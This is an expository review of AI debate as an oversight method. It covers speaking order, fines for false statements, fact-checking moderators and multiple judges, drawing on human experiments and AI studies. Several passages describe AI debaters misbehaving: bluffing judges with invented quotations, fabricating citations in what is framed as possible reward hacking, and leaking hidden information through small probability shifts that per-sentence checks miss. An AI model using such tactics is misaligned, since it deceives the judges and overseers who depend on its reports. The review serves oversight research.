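Speaking order affects cheap talk only if the advisers care somewhat about what is true. A debater with an assigned answer is an extremist in this model, so a better speaking order can help only by bringing out reasons and evidence that the judge can assess.

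### The second speaker's advantage in AI debate

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared sequential and simultaneous debates. The debates covered 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four AI models debated each other in pairs, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged them.

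The sequential debates worked as follows:

1. The first debater read a description of the judge and chose a position.
2. The second debater had to take the other position.
3. Each spoke three times, in turns of about 200 words, with the first debater always going first.
4. The researchers ran the debate again with the two models in opposite roles.

Each pair of models therefore held 290 debates. If order made no difference, the second debater should have won about 145 of them, and luck alone would rarely have raised that above about 162, or 56%. Second debaters won significantly more than 145 in five of the six pairs, so their true share in those pairs was probably well above half. The exception was the pairing of OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. o3 won 76% of those debates overall, so order could affect the result less.

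Carro and colleagues attribute the second debater's advantage to the judge's bias, but the way debaters chose positions could also explain it. The researchers wrote the description of the judge to conflict with the first debater's own views, and first debaters often switched to the position they thought this judge would like. The real judge had no such personality and was only told to be objective. Second debaters often had to defend the position the first had abandoned, which may have been the easier one.

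This could matter a lot, because the judge tended to favour the same position whoever argued for it. In sequential debates, about 86% of its verdicts on a typical question went the same way. Suppose that in 60% of debates, the first debater picked the position the judge usually ruled against. The second debater would then win about 57% of debates (0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14) even if speaking order had no effect.

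The study's questions also had no correct answers, so nobody can tell whether speaking second helped debaters mislead the judge. The study gives designers a reason to guard against an order effect, but it does not establish how large the effect is.

Researchers can take that precaution with little effort. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, many of the same researchers used simultaneous rounds, citing the 2025 result as the reason, and also swapped the order in which the two arguments appeared. Simultaneous writing gives the debaters equal information, but the judge still reads one argument first, so swapping the order is also useful. Swapping the finished texts would make no sense in a sequential round, because the second argument answers the first.

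### What happens when agents see each other's answers

Other research on the order of AI speakers comes from multi-agent debate, in which several AI agents discuss a question to improve their answers. The agents cooperate and may change their minds, and they usually do not argue fixed sides before a judge. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies of such debates and concludes that most designs are based on convention rather than systematic comparison.

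*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) compared two speaking orders. Three models judged 1,000 everyday disputes from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In the simultaneous version, the models gave verdicts independently, then read each other's reasons and could revise. In the sequential version, each model saw the verdicts of the models before it in the same round. Discussion continued until the models agreed or had completed four rounds.

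In simultaneous discussions between two models, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of disputes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% of those with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other two models changed theirs in 28% to 41% of disputes. But in sequential discussions, GPT-4.1 was highly likely to go along with earlier speakers. It seems to have been easily influenced only before it had given a verdict of its own.

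Human experts can behave in a similar way for a different reason. To look well informed, they may ignore their own evidence and repeat what earlier speakers said. Some committees try to prevent this by having the least expert members speak first, but Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001) showed in theory that this order is not always best. A committee of more able experts may even be more prone to this herding.

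AI debaters with assigned answers might let the first speaker decide what the debate is about, even though they cannot agree with that speaker's verdict. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) offers some evidence. Three small models discussed how 20 world events related to inflation, repeating each discussion five times under every protocol with matched instructions. In one protocol, agents saw what others had said in the same round, in another they saw only earlier rounds, and in a third they saw nothing the others said.

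Agents used less varied language when they could see each other's statements. On a scale from 0 to 1, diversity was 0.054 lower with same-round visibility and 0.077 lower with earlier-round visibility than with none. The agents mentioned each other slightly more often with same-round visibility than with earlier-round visibility, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The two protocols also did not differ significantly in how far the agents' forecasts converged.

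A fourth protocol, which reordered the speakers according to a judge's rankings, did produce more convergence. But it also silenced the lowest-ranked agent in the second round, so the new order may not have caused the convergence. The study measured vocabulary and agreement, and a designer can't infer from either whether the forecasts were accurate.

### Comparing the possible orders

Glazer and Rubinstein's result seems to favour sequential debate, while Carro and colleagues' favours simultaneous debate, but the two conflict less than they appear to. In Glazer and Rubinstein's simultaneous debate, each side makes one argument and nobody replies. Most AI debates have several rounds, so debaters who write at the same time can still answer each other in the next round. Simultaneous rounds therefore delay replies but keep most of the information they provide, except in the final round, which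 neither side can answer.

The following table counts the replies in a debate where each side has three turns:

| Order | Opponent's turns that A can answer | Opponent's turns that B can answer | Turns that nobody can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always goes first | 2 | 3 | B's last |
| Simultaneous openings, then A goes first | 2 | 3 | B's last |
| Simultaneous throughout | 2 | 2 | Both last turns |

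Simultaneous openings are useful because each side has to commit to a case before it sees the other's. Michael and colleagues' 2023 debates began this way. But if the debaters then take turns, the one who goes second still answers more of the opponent's arguments and has the last word.

Designers could instead run every sequential debate twice and swap who goes first. This is fair to both debaters, but it doubles the work, and the last turn in each debate still goes unanswered. A debater in training would speak last half the time and would still gain by saving a doubtful claim for that turn.

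Unlike simultaneous debate, holding two debates with the speaking order swapped can show the developer which verdicts are less reliable. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the honest debater speaks last and 60% when the honest debater speaks first, for an average of 75%. If errors in the two debates are independent, the verdicts will agree on 58% of questions, and the judge will be right on about 93% of those (0.54 / 0.58). The developer could send the other 42% to a stronger judge. In practice, agreement would probably be less reliable, because a difficult question may confuse the judge in both debates.

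Having both debaters write closing statements at the same time deals more directly with the advantage of speaking last. The statements may use only claims and evidence that have already appeared in the debate, so they should contain nothing new that needs an answer. For most AI debates, the best starting point seems to be simultaneous rounds followed by these closing statements, with the order in which the judge reads the two debaters swapped for half of the judgments.

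A fixed order makes more sense when the two sides have different jobs. If one debater lists claims and a challenger has to find a false one, the challenger must speak second. The challenger can safely speak last if the judge can check the claim it picks. Otherwise, the first debater needs a chance to reply.

To measure these effects, researchers would need questions with known answers and sides assigned at random. They could then record the judge's accuracy separately for debates when the correct side spoke first and when it spoke last. The difference between the two figures would measure the bias, which is 30 points in the invented example. Comparing their average with the judge's accuracy in simultaneous debates would show whether immediate replies are worth having.

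## Chairs, fact-checking and penalties for false statements

In a legislature, the presiding officer has the main responsibility for applying rules on speaking order and length, and decides who speaks and keeps them to the question under debate. Most parliaments rely on opponents to challenge false statements, and on sanctions for misleading the house, rather than asking the presiding officer to judge whether statements are true.

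| Job | Who does it in the House of Commons | Who could do it in an AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Allotting the floor | The Speaker, with wide discretion | Software that applies fixed turns |
| Keeping to the question | The Speaker | Software for repetition, a separate model for relevance |
| Policing truth | Opponents during the debate, the House itself afterwards | The opponent, with software for quotations and sums |

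Under the standing orders of the Commons, the Speaker can order an MP who persists in irrelevance or tedious repetition to stop speaking. Correcting a false statistic is up to other MPs.

The House of Commons can punish members who deliberately mislead it, but the process is slow. In June 2023 its Committee of Privileges concluded that Boris Johnson had deliberately misled MPs about gatherings in Downing Street during the pandemic. He had made the first misleading statement 18 months earlier, and he resigned as an MP before the report came out. A sanction that late would not help a judge who has to decide at the end of an AI debate.

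Chairs have good reason to stay out of disputes about facts. A Speaker who ruled on whether a tax cut had raised revenue would be taking a side in the debate, and the losing side would stop trusting the Speaker's other decisions.

### How one chair used a new power

Evidence on how chairs use their discretion comes from the US Supreme Court rather than a legislature. The justices normally question lawyers whenever they like, but in May 2020 the Court began to hear arguments by telephone because of the pandemic. *COVID-19 and Supreme Court Oral Argument* (Johnson, Sorenson and colleagues, 2021) quotes the Court's announcement of a different format, in which the Chief Justice asked questions first and the other justices followed in order of seniority.

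Jacobi, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Oral Argument in the Time of COVID*, compared these hearings with ones the same Court had held in person. They concluded that the format gave Chief Justice John Roberts new power, and that he used it, "knowingly or unknowingly", to benefit his ideological allies. He also interrupted the female justices disproportionately. In a follow-up, Ringsmuth, Sag and colleagues (2022), in *SCOTUS in the Time of COVID*, found that the other justices adapted their behaviour.

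The court moved to telephone arguments and adopted a fixed speaking order at the same time, during a pandemic, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It also covers only one chair, who had views on the cases and voted on them. The Speaker of the Commons gives up party ties and votes only to break a tie, which removes some of the temptation to favour certain speakers. Still, the seemingly neutral speaking order did not prevent favouritism, because the chair had to decide when each justice's time was up.

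AI debates can easily avoid this problem by having software end each turn at the word limit, whoever is speaking. In a parliament, a chair's discretion over who speaks can be useful, as when the president of the Bundestag let two dissenters speak against their leaders' wishes. An AI debate with two sides doesn't need that discretion because no other speakers are waiting to be called.

Software can also deal with repetition. In the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, 35% of the text GPT-4 quoted had already appeared in the same debate, compared with 3% for human debaters. A program could reject a quotation that the judge has already seen. Relevance is harder, because a point that looks like a digression may turn out to matter, and whoever rules on it has some of the power Roberts had.

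### An experiment with fines for lying

The strongest experimental evidence on truth-telling comes from Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*. They wanted to know when jurors can learn from rival expert witnesses, and used maths problems so that they could tell right decisions from wrong ones. The 324 participants were students at a large public university. Each round had four steps:

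1. The experimenters picked two students at random to act as experts and showed them the right answer to a problem with two options.
2. They promised one expert 50 cents for every listener who got the problem right, minus 50 cents for every listener who got it wrong. The other expert's pay was the reverse.
3. Each expert told the listeners that the answer was "a" or "b", and was free to lie.
4. The listeners had 60 seconds to answer. They won 50 cents if they were right, lost 50 cents if they were wrong and could leave the problem blank.

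Listeners knew that the experts had opposite interests, but not which one was on their side. The experimenters chose new experts for every problem, so nobody could build a reputation. A control group solved the problems without advice.

In some rounds, experts paid a fine of $1, $5 or $15 for a false statement. In others, the experimenters checked the statements, either always or at random by rolling a die, and sometimes also fined experts they caught making false ones. In a third set, the experts could give reasons and reply to each other up to three times, and the listeners read the transcript.

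The table gives the main results in percentage points, after adjusting for the difficulty of the problems and the students' ability.

| Rule | Change in experts' chance of telling the truth, compared with no extra rule | Change in listeners' chance of a right answer, compared with no advice |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts, no extra rule | – | +14 (not significant) |
| $1 fine | +41 | +51 |
| $5 fine | +45 | +50 |
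| $15 fine | +44 | +56 |
| Always checked, no fine | +22 (not significant) | +54 |
| Checked half the time, no fine | +5 (not significant) | +23 |
| Checked half the time, $1 fine if caught | +41 | +46 |
| Experts exchange reasons | −11 (not significant) | +44 |

Surprisingly, small fines made experts about as truthful as large ones. The opposed expert gained 50 cents for each listener who answered wrongly and lost 50 cents for each who answered correctly, so turning a right answer into a wrong one was worth $1. A $15 fine made lying unprofitable, since there were usually 11 listeners and fooling all of them would bring in only $11. But with a $1 fine, an expert could still profit from a lie that fooled two people.

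Boudreau and McCubbins do not establish why the small fine worked. Perhaps announcing any fine reminds people that lying is wrong, or perhaps the experts expected few listeners to believe a lie. If the fine worked by appealing to conscience, the result will not carry over to an AI debater trained on reward, which would learn to lie and pay the one-dollar fine.

Checking without a fine did not make the experts significantly more truthful. When the experimenters found a false statement, they silently replaced it with the right answer before the listeners saw it. Listeners did better because of these corrections, but nobody learned who had lied, so an expert had nothing to lose by lying. In an AI debate, a moderator who quietly deletes false claims would create the same incentive.

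The earnings do not clearly support the abstract's claim that competition between experts led to enough truth-telling to improve decisions even without another rule. Listeners who heard two experts and nothing else earned about six cents more per problem than the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their accuracy improved significantly in one of two analyses, but the gain came from rounds in which both experts told the truth. Listeners seem to have assumed that two experts who agreed must be honest. This worked because both experts lied about the same problem only twice in the rounds without an extra rule.

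### Reasons help less with hard problems

The rounds in which experts gave reasons are the closest to AI debate. The expert on the listeners' side always told the truth and the opposed expert always lied, yet listeners made much better decisions than they did alone. So conflicting advice that comes with reasons need not cause the confusion that may have hurt decision-makers in Hong Kong, who received only numbers.

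A second paper shows where this benefit stops. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, divided the students at the median score on a standard maths test, and divided the problems by whether more than half of the control group had solved them. These are the estimated earnings per problem in cents:

| Rule | Weaker students | Stronger students | Easy problems | Hard problems |
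|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Two experts, no extra rule | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| $1 fine | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| $15 fine | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| Checked half the time, no fine | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |
| Experts exchange reasons for free | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Experts pay $1 to give a reason | 24 | 35 | 41 | 12 |

(One estimate is above the 50-cent maximum because it comes from a statistical model.)

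With fines, weaker students did almost as well as stronger ones. The researchers say that exchanging reasons also closed the gap, but only in the sense that the remaining difference was not statistically significant. When experts had to pay to give reasons, the gap was 11 cents, almost the same as the significant 12-cent gap with no extra rule.

The results for hard problems matter most for AI debate, which is meant for questions that the judge can't answer alone. Hearing the experts' reasons helped listeners a great deal on easy problems, but on hard ones they averaged 12 cents, no more than when the experts gave only their answers. A listener who answered every problem and averaged 12 cents would be right 62% of the time. With a $15 fine, the figure would be 90%. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the arguments about hard problems were too difficult to follow, or that the experts ended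 up accusing each other of lying.

Fines kept working on hard problems because the experimenters knew the right answer and could fine every liar. An AI company that knew the right answer would not need a debate. The experiment also never tested fines when speakers could give reasons, so it does not show what happens when a speaker can avoid a fine by making a misleading argument out of true statements.

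The estimate of −9 cents suggests that partial checking can be worse than none. Listeners who knew the experimenters checked half the time may have trusted statements that nobody had checked. The estimate could also be noise, since listeners did better on hard problems than on easy ones when the experimenters added a $1 fine to the same rule.

### Warning politicians about fact-checkers

Outside the laboratory, a threat to a politician's reputation can work like a fine. Before the November 2012 US elections, Nyhan and Reifler (2015) ran a field experiment on nearly 1,200 state legislators in nine states where PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, had a local affiliate. According to Pacific Standard's *Fact Checking Might Make Politicians More Honest*, they divided the legislators at random into three groups. One group received letters about the damage a bad fact-check could do to their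 reputation and chances of re-election. Another received letters saying only that researchers were studying politicians' accuracy, in case feeling watched was enough to change behaviour. The third group received no letters.

Legislators who received the warning letters were less likely to get a negative rating from PolitiFact or to have their accuracy questioned in public. Because legislators were assigned to groups at random, the letters probably caused the difference. But less criticism does not necessarily mean fewer false statements, since legislators could also have avoided criticism by making fewer claims that anyone could check. An AI debater threatened with a penalty might also become vague to avoid it.

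Penalties for false statements do not necessarily make listeners more trusting. *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion* (Nyhan, 2010) describes a telephone survey in which some Americans heard that White House officials had testified to Congress that private pension accounts would bring higher returns, while others heard that the officials had said so in a press release. Witnesses who lie to Congress can face prosecution, yet presenting claims as testimony had minimal effect on people's opinions about this issue and three others. Most of Nyhan's other experiments, including some that mentioned an oath, gave similar results.

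The students in the maths experiments, by contrast, took a paid quiz on the rules before they started, so they knew the penalty for lying. This may be why they made good use of the experts' statements. A judge in an AI debate should likewise know which statements someone has checked and what happens to a debater who fails the check.

### Verified quotations

AI debate researchers have mostly limited fact-checking to verifying quotations. In Michael and colleagues' 2023 debates, the software highlighted genuine quotations in yellow and listed them beside the transcript in the order they appeared in the story.

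Certification alone did not stop deception. Lone consultants had the same tool and used more new quotations per round than debaters, yet those assigned the wrong answer still fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant had withheld the key evidence. Most of debate's lead over consultancy in judge accuracy (84% against 74%) must so have come from having an opponent who could quote the missing passage. The lead disappeared when GPT-4 argued instead of people (78% for debate, 80% for consultancy). GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and was bad at defending wrong answers.

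A certified quote can still mislead. Suppose the question is whether a captain was willing to sell her ship. One debater quotes her as saying, "I would never sell her." The software confirms that these words are in the story, but the next line is, "Not for less than a million, anyway." Only an opponent who has read the story will point this out.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested how the quotation tool affects judges' accuracy. Their software marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and they told the judge to trust only the verified ones. With the tool, AI judges were right 76% of the time after debates and 54% after consultancies, compared with 48% with no help. Without the tool, accuracy fell under both protocols because debaters with the wrong answer could lie more easily. AI judges did best when they saw quotations without arguments.

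That last result does not justify banning arguments, because in about a quarter of the debates that human judges got wrong, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and some answers needed a long inference from the text. The AI judges sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite their instructions, so it may be safer to replace a quotation that fails verification with a visible note.

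These older experiments test only part of what debate is for. Kenton and colleagues object that the judge's ignorance was artificial, since the judge could have read the story. In a debate about a mathematical proof, the judge may have the whole text and still not understand it. In that case, a certified quotation doesn't help.

### What should happen to a debater caught lying

Irving and colleagues originally wanted judges to rule as harshly as possible against any debater caught lying. Because their honest debaters made mistakes, Michael and colleagues instead told judges only to work out which answer was right. Judges still usually decided strongly against a debater they caught in an obvious lie.

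This habit sometimes led judges to the wrong answer. In 8% of the debates that judges got wrong, or about two debates, the honest debater was caught saying something false. One had misread the story, and another had lied on purpose, thinking it would help. A dishonest debater could also persuade the judge that the honest one was lying. If any false statement lost the debate, a dishonest debater would therefore have a reason to search for trivial slips instead of arguing about the question.

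A developer can instead deduct a penalty from the debater's reward and leave the judge free to decide the question. Kenton and colleagues did this in their 2026 training experiments, though only for length and format. A critic that exceeded its word limit lost reward in proportion to the excess, and a player that did not lay out its reasoning in the required form received −1 in place of its whole reward. The experiments had no penalty for false statements. Critics bluffed a weak judge with invented quotations from the solution, and a simple text search of the solution would have caught at least those presented as exact.

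Other claims need a checker that can make mistakes, and the right penalty then depends on how good the checker is. Let g be how much a false statement raises a debater's chance of winning, compared with the best true statement available. Let p be the chance that the checker flags a false statement, f the chance that it flags a true one, and F the penalty, where a win is worth 1. Lying does not pay if

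(p − f) × F > g

Suppose a lie adds 0.2 to the chance of winning, and the checker flags half of all false statements and a tenth of true ones. The penalty then has to be more than half the value of a win to deter lying. If the checker flags true and false statements equally often, no penalty is large enough.

Honest debaters also lose points when the checker marks a true statement as false. With a penalty of 0.5, they lose an average of 0.05 per true statement, so an honest debater who makes ten statements expects to lose half the value of a win and would learn to say less.

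Checking fewer statements more carefully would be fairer. Suppose a person examines one statement in 20, chosen at random, and flags 90% of false ones and 2% of true ones. The penalty now has to be about 4.5 to deter the same lie (0.2 / (0.05 × 0.88)), but an honest debater loses less than 0.005 per true statement on average, about a tenth as much as before. However, rare, very large penalties could make training unstable, and this method works only for statements that a person can check, given enough time.

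### Who checks the checker

A judge who can't tell whether a claim is true usually can't tell whether a fact-checker is right about it either. This problem is smallest for mechanical checks, such as whether a quotation matches a text, a sum is correct or a program gives the stated output. Anyone can do these checks, so the judge doesn't have to trust the debater or the moderator.

Checking whether a cited source exists is harder than it sounds. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, used a language model with web search to check citations from other models. When its searches stopped working well, the checker failed to confirm real works, so it overcounted fabrications. A penalty based on this checker would have punished debaters for citing genuine sources. Naboulsi measured the checker's errors in several ways, including by having it judge some citations again,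 but one person supplied all the human labels used to validate it.

The same study suggests that requiring sources without checking them would do harm. It tested 12 versions of openly available models on 900 questions in law, science and medicine. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others had been trained further to act as assistants. Asking for citations made the assistant versions fabricate much more often and the base models slightly less often, a difference of 48 percentage points between the two effects. A simple scoring model that used only surface features of the citations, without checking whether they existed, scored the assistant versions' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. Naboulsi does not claim to have proved that training rewards caused the fabrication, since the models may just have been following the instruction to cite. But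 a judge who is impressed by citations without checking them would also encourage debaters to fabricate sources.

Human judges can't reliably notice false claims unaided. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a series of experiments published in 2026, found that AI models were equally persuasive when arguing for true and false claims if the listener started with little confidence. It also reports that people who were already confident of the truth were harder to mislead. This offers little reassurance, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

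Checking whether a source supports a claim, or whether an inference is sound, takes the same judgment as deciding the debate. If a model could do this reliably, the developer could use it as the judge. Otherwise, its findings are just more advice for the judge to weigh. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes auditing a critic before relying on it, to see whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge examines what the critic says. A moderator needs the same audit. In that study, a critic's opinion made some judges less careful. An official-looking "false" label might have an even stronger effect, though nobody seems to have tested this.

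The opponent has an advantage over a neutral checker because it gains by finding the errors that matter and has to convince the judge of each one. Some theorists would rely on this incentive alone. Buhl and colleagues, for example, base their safety case on debate games that reward honesty, so that no one has to identify and penalise individual lies. But the opponent may also report errors that do not exist. A sensible design would have software check what it can and show the judge the results, leaving the rest to the debaters.

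### How a moderator can bias a debate

A moderator who removes false statements also decides what the judge will read. Suppose Alice and Bob each make five true and relevant points, and the moderator wrongly removes one of Alice's because it cites an unfamiliar source. Everything left in the transcript is true, but Bob now appears to have the stronger case. Random mistakes of this kind would even out over many debates, but if one kind of answer tended to depend on unfamiliar sources, debaters who defended it would lose more often. Debaters in training would then learn to avoid those answers, whether or not they were right.

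Filtering can also give the judge false confidence. If one statement in five is false and the moderator removes half of the false ones, about 11% of the remaining statements are false (0.1 / 0.9). A judge who assumes that every statement left in the transcript has been checked would be better off reading the unfiltered debate and being suspicious of both sides.

Debaters would still have a lot of freedom even if every false statement were blocked. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can often win with many different sets of true statements and can choose among them for its own reasons. For example, an AI system correctly arguing that a bridge is unsafe could pick the true facts that make one contractor look worst. The judge would reach the right verdict about the bridge but form a slanted view of the contractor.

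Holland and colleagues worked out how far this can go in a mathematical model of debate. One debater reports a probability for each step of a long calculation, and the other may challenge any report. The judge accepts reports that are close enough to the truth. If the allowed error is one percentage point and the true figure is 50%, a debater could report 50.5% to hint that some unrelated claim is true, or 49.5% to hint that it is false. No single report would lose a challenge, but over hundreds of rounds the pattern becomes readable. The amount a debater can reveal this way grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while small shifts leave the result of the debate unchanged.

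Their partial remedy is to look for discrepancies that persist over many rounds instead of judging each report separately. This gives the judge more work and blocks only the trick they studied, and they have not tested it on real AI debaters. Designers still have a reason to check whole transcripts for slant, because a moderator who checks one sentence at a time will find nothing wrong.

Developers can test a moderator for bias much as they would test a judge. On questions with known answers, they can count how many true statements it removes from the side that is right and from the side that is wrong. They can also swap the debaters' names on the same statements and see whether its decisions change. Both tests require a full record of what the moderator removed and why. The judge should also see each removal, just as the whole House sees an MP withdraw a remark when required to, and the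 debater should be able to contest it.

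## One judge or several

After a moderator has checked what it can, someone still has to decide who won. In a legislature, hundreds of members talk and then vote. Most AI debates have one judge, so a mistake the judge tends to make can decide every debate in which it comes up.

The Condorcet jury theorem gives conditions under which adding judges helps. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). If all three always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 70%. If each is right only 40% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 35% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

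If judges talk before they vote, one can point out something the others missed, but they can also talk each other into the same mistake. The voting rule affects whether they honestly share what they know.

### Why unanimity can discourage honesty

In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006) argued that a group can share information less fully when its decision has to be unanimous than under other voting rules. Many people expect the opposite, since unanimity requires convincing every member.

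Their example is a jury of three, with a defendant who is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each juror privately sees one piece of evidence. Suppose it points the right way 80% of the time. Before voting, the jurors all announce what their evidence showed, and nobody can check these claims. Cautious jurors want to convict only if all three pieces point to guilt, while hasty jurors want to convict if even one does. Each juror is equally likely to be either type and does not know the others' types.

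Ann is a hasty juror whose evidence points to innocence. If the other two report honestly, a lie from Ann can make a difference in three situations:

| The other two jurors | Effect of Ann's lie under unanimity | Effect under majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious, both saw signs of guilt | They convict, as Ann wants | They convict, as Ann wants |
| One of each type, both saw signs of guilt | The cautious one convicts, as Ann wants | None, since Ann and the hasty one convict anyway |
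| Both hasty, both saw signs of innocence | None, since Ann can still block a conviction | They convict, and Ann cannot stop them |

Under unanimity, Ann has nothing to lose by lying. Under majority rule, the lie helps her 4% of the time and hurts her 13%, so she does better to tell the truth. Majority rule does not guarantee honesty, though. If 70% of jurors were cautious, the lie would help her 8% of the time and hurt her only 5%.

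Austen-Smith and Feddersen proved that under unanimity everyone can be fully honest only if the members know that they would always agree after seeing all the evidence. Such a group can be honest under any voting rule. They also describe an earlier result by Peter Coughlan that no voting rule will get members to share everything if they know that their biases differ. Asking members to declare their biases before a discussion may therefore make it less honest. This is a problem for parliaments, where a member's party reveals much about their biases.

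The model assumes that members cannot prove what they say. If they can back their reports with verifiable evidence, unanimity is, in theory, better than other rules.

### What happens when people can talk

Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, had groups decide by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Some groups had common interests and others conflicting ones. When members could not talk, the three rules led to significantly different outcomes, much as theory predicts. Free discussion narrowed the differences and improved efficiency under every rule. If discussion brings everyone to the same view, the number of votes required no longer matters.

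The narrowing may depend on talk being free, because the differences returned in experiments that charged for communication. It may also depend on who is talking. The results in *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees* (Le Quement and Marcin, 2020) fit a model in which people differ in their capacity for strategic reasoning. If people are honest partly because they do not work out when lying would benefit them, AI judges that do work it out could be less honest.

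AI judges have less reason to mislead each other than jurors do. They all read the same transcript, so a judge who notices a flaw can point to it and the others can check it. A developer could still recreate Ann's problem by telling one judge to be lenient and another to be strict, then rewarding each for getting the panel to reach the verdict it prefers. Rewarding each judge for the accuracy of its own vote would avoid this.

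### Human judges, alone and in groups

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, tested single judges and groups on ten scientific and technical topics, such as quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. Each topic had ten subtopics. The procedure had four steps:

1. Participants chose between two general statements, such as that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. Their answers divided them into roughly equal groups with right and wrong prior beliefs.
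2. They chose between two specific statements, such as that the US banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. They read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single consultant.
4. They answered again.

After the debate, some participants also discussed the question, either with other people for three to ten minutes or with two AI models assigned to opposite sides. The group votes were hypothetical because the researchers formed the groups afterwards, sorting 216 people from the debate and discussion experiments into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. In a weighted vote, more confident judges counted for more.

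The p-values below allow for the number of comparisons.

| Protocol | Sample | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, before talking to other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, before talking to two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
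| Majority vote after debate | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Weighted vote after debate | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

(The researchers count 507 human decisions in total, but the five samples of people add up to 493. The p-value for the related subtopic compares the final accuracy with guessing.)

Of the 92 people in the main debate condition, 19 switched from a wrong answer to a right one and four switched the other way. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among those who started with the wrong general belief and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who started with the right one. Neither change was significant on its own (p = 0.163 and p = 1.0). After consultancy, 16 people switched to a right answer and 18 switched to a wrong one. Yet confidence rose more after consultancy (from 57 to 73) than after debate (from 58 to 68).

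The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The two groups finished nine points apart, a gap that could be due to chance in samples this small. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that debate improved people's judgments than that debate works better than consultancy.

Condorcet's arithmetic explains most of the apparent benefit of voting. Individually, the 216 judges improved by 13 points. If they went from 45% to 58%, a majority of three independent judges would go from 43% to 62%, which is almost exactly what the researchers found. Voting made the judges look less accurate before the debate and more accurate after it. The p-values compare each voting method with its own starting point, so they do not show that a group beats a single judge. Weighted voting led simple voting by two groups out of 72.

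Answers given with high confidence were right more often. In a pooled sample of people who had read a debate, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75. Talking to other people afterwards raised confidence from 66 to 71 without improving accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% (p = 1.0). Among people who talked to two AI models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1% (p = 1.0).

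### Judges who already have a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject many people feel strongly about. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and the judges could question them.

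| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Difference in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points (p < 0.01) |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points (p < 0.01) |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (p = 0.2) |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues say that people with mainstream beliefs benefited most, but that difference comes from consultancy, which lowered the mainstream group's accuracy. When a consultant argued against a judge's initially correct answer, mainstream judges kept that answer in only 39.5% of 76 sessions, compared with 60.9% of 64 sessions for sceptics. Perhaps people who trust official science were also more willing to trust an AI adviser that cited sources.

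The final version of the study adds claims about climate change. Rahman and colleagues report that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. But the consultants in both this study and the 2026 experiment were wrong half the time, and people who use AI systems have usually learned to expect them to be right more often than that.

### Judges who trust the machine

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied what people do when they know an AI system is usually right. The researchers gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on surgery, two areas of law, and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, saw GPT-4's answer, spent about 20 minutes researching online, and gave a final estimate. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list of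 research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

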